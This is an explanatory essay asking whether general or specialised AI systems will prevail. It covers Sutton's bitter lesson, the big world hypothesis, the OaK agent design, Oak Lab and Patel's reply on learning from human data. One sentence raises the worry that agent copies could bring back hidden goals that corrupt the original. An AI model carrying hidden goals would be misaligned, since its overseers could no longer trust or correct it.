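There are at least four possible explanations for these leads, and they have very different implications for the models reading.

Specialisation may have a lasting advantage. Goldfeder and colleagues compare AI systems to living things, which rarely thrive in every environment because a trait that helps in one often hurts in another. They also expect markets to abandon models that are too costly or unreliable for a given job. The biological comparison assumes fixed resources, but a general model can be made larger because its many users share the cost. The argument about cost is stronger, because even if a general model eventually plays chess as well as Stockfish, it will be a poor choice for analysing millions of games if it uses 10,000 times as much computation per move.

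Perhaps no laboratory has seriously tried to make its general model good at these tasks. This seems the best explanation for chess, where a small transformer became very strong once it had suitable data. It fits proteins less well. In 2025 OpenAI described GPT-4b micro, a language model it had developed for designing proteins, and found that larger versions with more data did predictably better. OpenAI had both the interest and the data, but at that time it built a separate specialised model.

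Text may also be a poor way to represent some kinds of data. When researchers gave a language model graphs through a small learned encoder instead of as text, its accuracy rose by up to 73 percentage points. But text can't explain every case, since a chess position fits on one line and a protein sequence is already a string of letters. In one set of spatial puzzles that Rezaee discusses, models did better with a written description than with a picture. Where text is the problem, a broad model that accepts more kinds of input may solve it. *AMix-2* (2026), for example, describes a language model whose vocabulary includes protein sequences as well as words. If such models outperform specialised systems, that would support the view that the bitter lesson favours general models.

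The simplest explanation is that general models need more time. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese summary of OpenAI's tests, provides some evidence for this. The score for ranking mutations by their effect on a protein's stability rose from 0.41 for GPT-5.6 to 0.57 for GPT-6.2. But specialised tools are improving too, so general models will catch up only if they improve faster. Few published comparisons repeat the same test over time, so it is hard to tell whether they are.

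An experiment could separate these explanations. A laboratory would add a specialist model's training data to a broad model's training, once as text and once through an encoder designed for that kind of data. It would do this at several model sizes, and also train a specialist model with the same data and computation.

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Lasting advantage | The specialist stays ahead in every version, and the gap doesn't shrink with size |
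| Nobody has tried | Adding the data as text closes most of the gap |
| Text is a poor format | Text helps little, but the encoder closes most of the gap |
| Too little time | The gap shrinks with each new general model, even without the extra data |

Specialised systems may lead for different reasons on different tasks. I suspect they lead in chess mostly because nobody has tried to match them with a general model, that format explains much of the problem with graphs, and that time will make the most difference in protein design. I am less sure about structure prediction, because the gap between 0.38 and 0.93 is so large that any of the four explanations could be responsible.

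Protein design also allows a cheaper test. OpenAI could repeat its experiment with the same five targets, laboratory and number of designs, but let the general model choose the amino acids and the candidates as well as the shapes. The best current specialised tools would design a second batch for comparison. If the two batches did equally well, both on these targets and on targets with no published binders, that would show that a general model could do an entire task that needed three specialised networks in 2026.

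## Sutton's own view of language models and continual learning

Sutton expects a future of agents that all use the same learning method, never stop learning, and come to know different things because their surroundings differ. He does not expect narrow specialists, or broad models that have finished learning, to prevail. His opinion is worth considering, but it can't settle what the history of chess, Go, speech and vision supports, because anyone can examine those cases and authors can misjudge the implications of their own essays.

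### Whether language models follow the lesson

In the September 2025 interview, Patel asked about people who cite the essay to justify larger language models. Sutton answered that these models clearly use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". Adding more human knowledge improves the models, which feels good, as it did to the chess researchers. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, because such systems can keep getting new data after the internet's text runs out. That would be "another instance of the bitter lesson".

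Language models do depend heavily on the choice of text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined training recipes and text collections published between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the computation needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and better models and training techniques cut it by a factor of 3.7. Their largest training runs used only about 1/17,000 of the computation used for BloombergGPT, so the ratio between these two factors may differ for large models.

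But Sutton now uses "human knowledge" more broadly than he did in 2019, when he mostly meant what researchers wrote into a program. The speech recognisers and image networks he counted as winners learned from recordings of people talking and photographs labelled by people. If learning from human data counts as building in human knowledge, then the winning methods in two of his four cases relied partly on human knowledge. Learning from experience may still work better than learning from human text, but that is a new forecast, and Go is the only one of the four cases that tests it directly.

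Sutton is also less attached to the lesson than many of its admirers. Patel asked whether it would still hold once AI systems could do AI research, since more computation would then provide more hours of research, as it can't with human researchers. Sutton doubted that these systems' expertise would help, because AlphaZero had improved on AlphaGo by doing without outside expertise. He then set the question aside because he doesn't claim that the lesson must hold in the future. If more computation can provide more engineering work, that weakens the main reason to expect hand-built narrow systems to lose.

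### The big world hypothesis

Sutton's case against finished models rests on the *big world hypothesis*. Khurram Javed, then his doctoral student, presented it in a 2023 talk, which Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023) summarises. The hypothesis is that, for many problems, the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent could not represent the best possible behaviour even with unlimited data. Sutton's example is a new employee, who becomes useful by learning about particular colleagues and clients that no earlier training could have covered.

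This combines two claims: that some information isn't available in advance, and that all of it wouldn't fit in the agent anyway.

Suppose 70% of managers want short reports and 30% want long ones. A model with no information about its own manager does best by always writing short reports, which satisfies 70% of managers. An agent that learns its manager's preference from the first report or two can satisfy nearly all of them. More training on managers in general wouldn't close this gap. However, the manager could state the preference in the prompt, or the software could keep notes. The example shows that an agent has to learn on the job, but not that it has to store what it learns in its parameters, as Sutton wants.

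The second claim is that an agent with limited capacity does better if it keeps learning. Imagine an agent that can store good responses to 1,000 situations, in a world with a million equally common ones. If it stops learning, it can handle 0.1% of them. But if it meets the same 800 situations throughout one month and a different 800 the next, it can handle almost everything it meets by continuing to learn and forgetting what it no longer needs. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) proposes test environments in which the best agent of any finite size never stops learning. Extra capacity would never bring diminishing returns in these environments, so the hypothesis gives no reason to stop scaling.

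Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) argue in *The World Is Bigger!* that making an agent larger does not remove the capacity problem, because the agent is part of its world and so always smaller than it. They represent the world as a computation that can run any program, with the agent as one finite piece of it, and prove that the agent's size always limits it. They then give the agent a goal, called *interactivity*, that requires it to keep learning whatever its size. In their experiments, interactivity is roughly how much better the agent predicts its own future experience than a copy that has stopped learning.

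The goal rewards continued learning by definition, so the proof can't show that an agent with an ordinary job would benefit from it. The experiments also suggest that today's methods are poorly suited to the task. Deep nonlinear networks, the usual kind, struggled to sustain their interactivity, while linear ones did better as they grew.

### A general method inside each agent

If the hypothesis is right, the best system resembles neither a finished broad model nor a set of narrow ones.

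| | Finished broad model | Set of narrow systems | Sutton's agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users' systems have in common | All the parameters | Perhaps a training method | A learning method, and perhaps starting parameters |
| When learning stops | Before release | Before release | Never |
| What determines the speciality | Nothing; one model serves everyone | A designer's choice of task | The agent's goal and surroundings |

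MuZero's networks were narrow, as Ord noticed, because DeepMind chose one game for each. Sutton's kind of agent, placed in a hospital, would come to specialise in that hospital without anyone having to define the task or guess its boundaries. If its owner moved it to a warehouse, it would start to specialise in the warehouse.

Unlike children, these agents need not all learn about the world from nothing, because people could copy one that had already learned. Sutton thinks this would save far more than learning from people does. Copies could also study different subjects and report back. If they could pool everything they learned, the result would be one very broad model that keeps learning. But Sutton isn't sure that this is possible, since a copy might change too much to merge with the original, or bring back hidden goals that corrupt it. His approach could therefore lead to one broad agent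 or many specialised ones, depending on whether someone solves this technical problem.

Agents that learn separately also lose some of the savings from sharing costs. If a million users each had an agent with its own trillion parameters, storing the parameters at one byte each would take a million terabytes, and the learning would be an additional cost.

### OaK and Oak Lab

Sutton and Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, in July 2026 to build such agents. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes their long-term goal, an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts. A human brain uses roughly that much power, and separate agents would be much more affordable if they used so little.

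The company shares its name with Sutton's design for an agent, OaK, which stands for "options and knowledge". His abstract, NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, lists three special features. The first is that every part of the agent keeps learning. The second is that each parameter has its own *step size*, which controls how far an error moves it, and the agent learns the step sizes too. In the simplest kind of network, the rule would be

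change in w_i = α_i × error × x_i

where w_i is a parameter, x_i is the input it multiplies and α_i is its step size. An agent could learn small step sizes for facts that rarely change, such as how doors work, and large ones for facts that often do, such as where people left the keys. This might let it learn new things without overwriting old ones. Existing tools may not be good enough for this. *Position* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that two very common training methods, RMSProp and Adam, adapted step sizes poorly even in a simple continual-learning problem.

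The third feature is that the agent invents its own abstractions, in five steps. A robot in a warehouse might go through them like this:

1. It constructs a feature of its situation, such as "the storeroom door is open".
2. It sets itself the subtask of making that feature true.
3. It learns an *option*, which is a way of acting together with a rule for when to stop.
4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts what will follow from using it.
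5. It plans with that model, treating "open the door" as one step instead of thousands of small movements.

Sutton's OaK design contains nothing about particular things in the world, such as doors. 胡 (2026) reports in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* that, in a talk in Shanghai in July 2026, Sutton treated even three-dimensional space as a detail of our particular world that an agent should discover for itself. He also admitted that nobody can build OaK yet and said that artificial general intelligence might take another 5, 10 or even 20 years.

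Sutton and Javed explained their plans that summer in an interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Sutton estimated that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence, though this is an impression, not a measurement. He also called the models an amazing scientific breakthrough, according to a Chinese translation, 网易's *强化学习之父：“我没疯，是整个AI圈疯了* (2026). He thinks they lack the ability to keep learning from experience after release, form new abstractions and correct their picture of the world.

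He was more confident about *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. He called it "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, an algorithm he and his colleagues had developed. The published algorithm keeps resetting a few of a network's least useful units, which preserves the network's ability to learn new things. Keeping old knowledge is a different problem, so Oak Lab still has to demonstrate the cure for forgetting.

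### Patel's reply

A week after interviewing Sutton, Patel (2025) argued in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* that imitation and reinforcement learning are complementary. He borrowed the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's comparison of human text to fossil fuels. Both are limited, but civilisation needed fossil fuels to get from water wheels to solar panels. In the same way, Patel argued, a model that has learned to imitate people can then learn from results.

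Sutton had already agreed in the interview that starting with human knowledge doesn't have to be harmful, but said that in practice it always has been, perhaps because researchers become locked into it. AlphaGo is a counterexample. It learned from human games first and still became superhuman, and DeepMind stopped using human games within two years of AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol. As Patel says, human data didn't seriously harm AlphaGo, but stopped helping much at a large enough scale.

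AlphaZero's success without human data is also a weaker precedent than it looks. Two programs that move at random will sometimes reach checkmate, so AlphaZero had wins and losses to learn from at the start. A language model with random parameters and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has one chance in 10^5000 of writing any particular proof of 1,000 tokens. Even if very many proofs were acceptable, it would practically never earn a reward. A model that has learned from human text might succeed once in 200 attempts, which is often enough to start learning from rewards. Patel acknowledges that someone may eventually find a way to learn such tasks from scratch, but nobody knew how in 2025.

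Patel also points out that labs already train language models with reinforcement learning. Sutton had objected that the models have no goal and get no feedback on whether they said the right thing. That objection applies to training on next-word prediction, but not to o3 or Ring-Zero, which received rewards for solving problems. Sutton himself conceded that a model searching for a proof has a goal.

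Patel also concedes that people still design the practice tasks, that the models need far more examples than a person does, and that they learn nothing lasting from the enormous amount of computation used to run them. He expects language models to reach general intelligence first, but he thinks the systems they then build will almost certainly follow Sutton's vision. Sutton has moved a little closer to Patel's view too. In July 2026 he told reporters that eight years of focus on human data had disappointed him, but that the arrival of agents was a chance to return to learning from experience (金, 2026, *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*).

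Sutton and developers still disagree sharply about synthetic data, the text that models generate for training. Sutton and Javed call it "a big mistake", because no simulator is as complex as the world. Developers have found it very useful. *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, September 2026) is an interview with three people who train models. According to 张's summary in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, one of them, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra, estimated that synthetic examples of reasoning take a model about 80% of the way to its final state before the main reinforcement learning begins.

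### Generalisation since 2025

Sutton's most sweeping claim in 2025 was that "we're not seeing" transfer anywhere. In his view, training finds a solution to the problems a network is given, but nothing in the procedure favours solutions that also work on other problems. When a network generalises well, he thinks it is because researchers kept adjusting it until it did.

This claim was too strong even then, because Hernandez and colleagues had already measured transfer from ordinary text to Python. The results of 2026 make it even harder to defend. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, whose solution could not have been in their training data. Sutton might not count a proof, since he had said that mathematics is more like planning than like learning about the physical world. GPT-6.2's protein designs are a better test by his standards because laboratory measurements showed which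 ones worked, although specialised networks had helped to choose them.

In June 2026, according to The Decoder, Sutton also argued that generative AI can't evaluate its own outputs and so can't make real discoveries. The Navier–Stokes solution, which came three months later with little human direction, counts against this. A narrower version of his complaint still holds, which is that no automatic method reliably makes a network generalise well. Developers still choose the mix of training data partly by trial and error.

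His criticism of models that stop learning has held up better. Charlie O'Neill, another of Patel's guests in September 2026, said that a model starts to lose its general abilities after developers make a few hundred small updates to it for one company. Reinforcement learning does less damage because it changes the parameters very little, but this also means it adds little new knowledge. Millidge added that a model eventually stops improving under continued training, so developers have to train a new one.

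The gap between updates is shrinking, however. O'Neill described how the developers of Composer, a programming model, test a new version every five hours and release it if it has improved. Major releases now come about every three months, and Patel's guests expect them to become weekly, then daily, then hourly. If a developer updated a model every hour with lessons from all its users, the model would be learning continually, much as Sutton wants, and it would still be one broad model with the same parameters for everyone.
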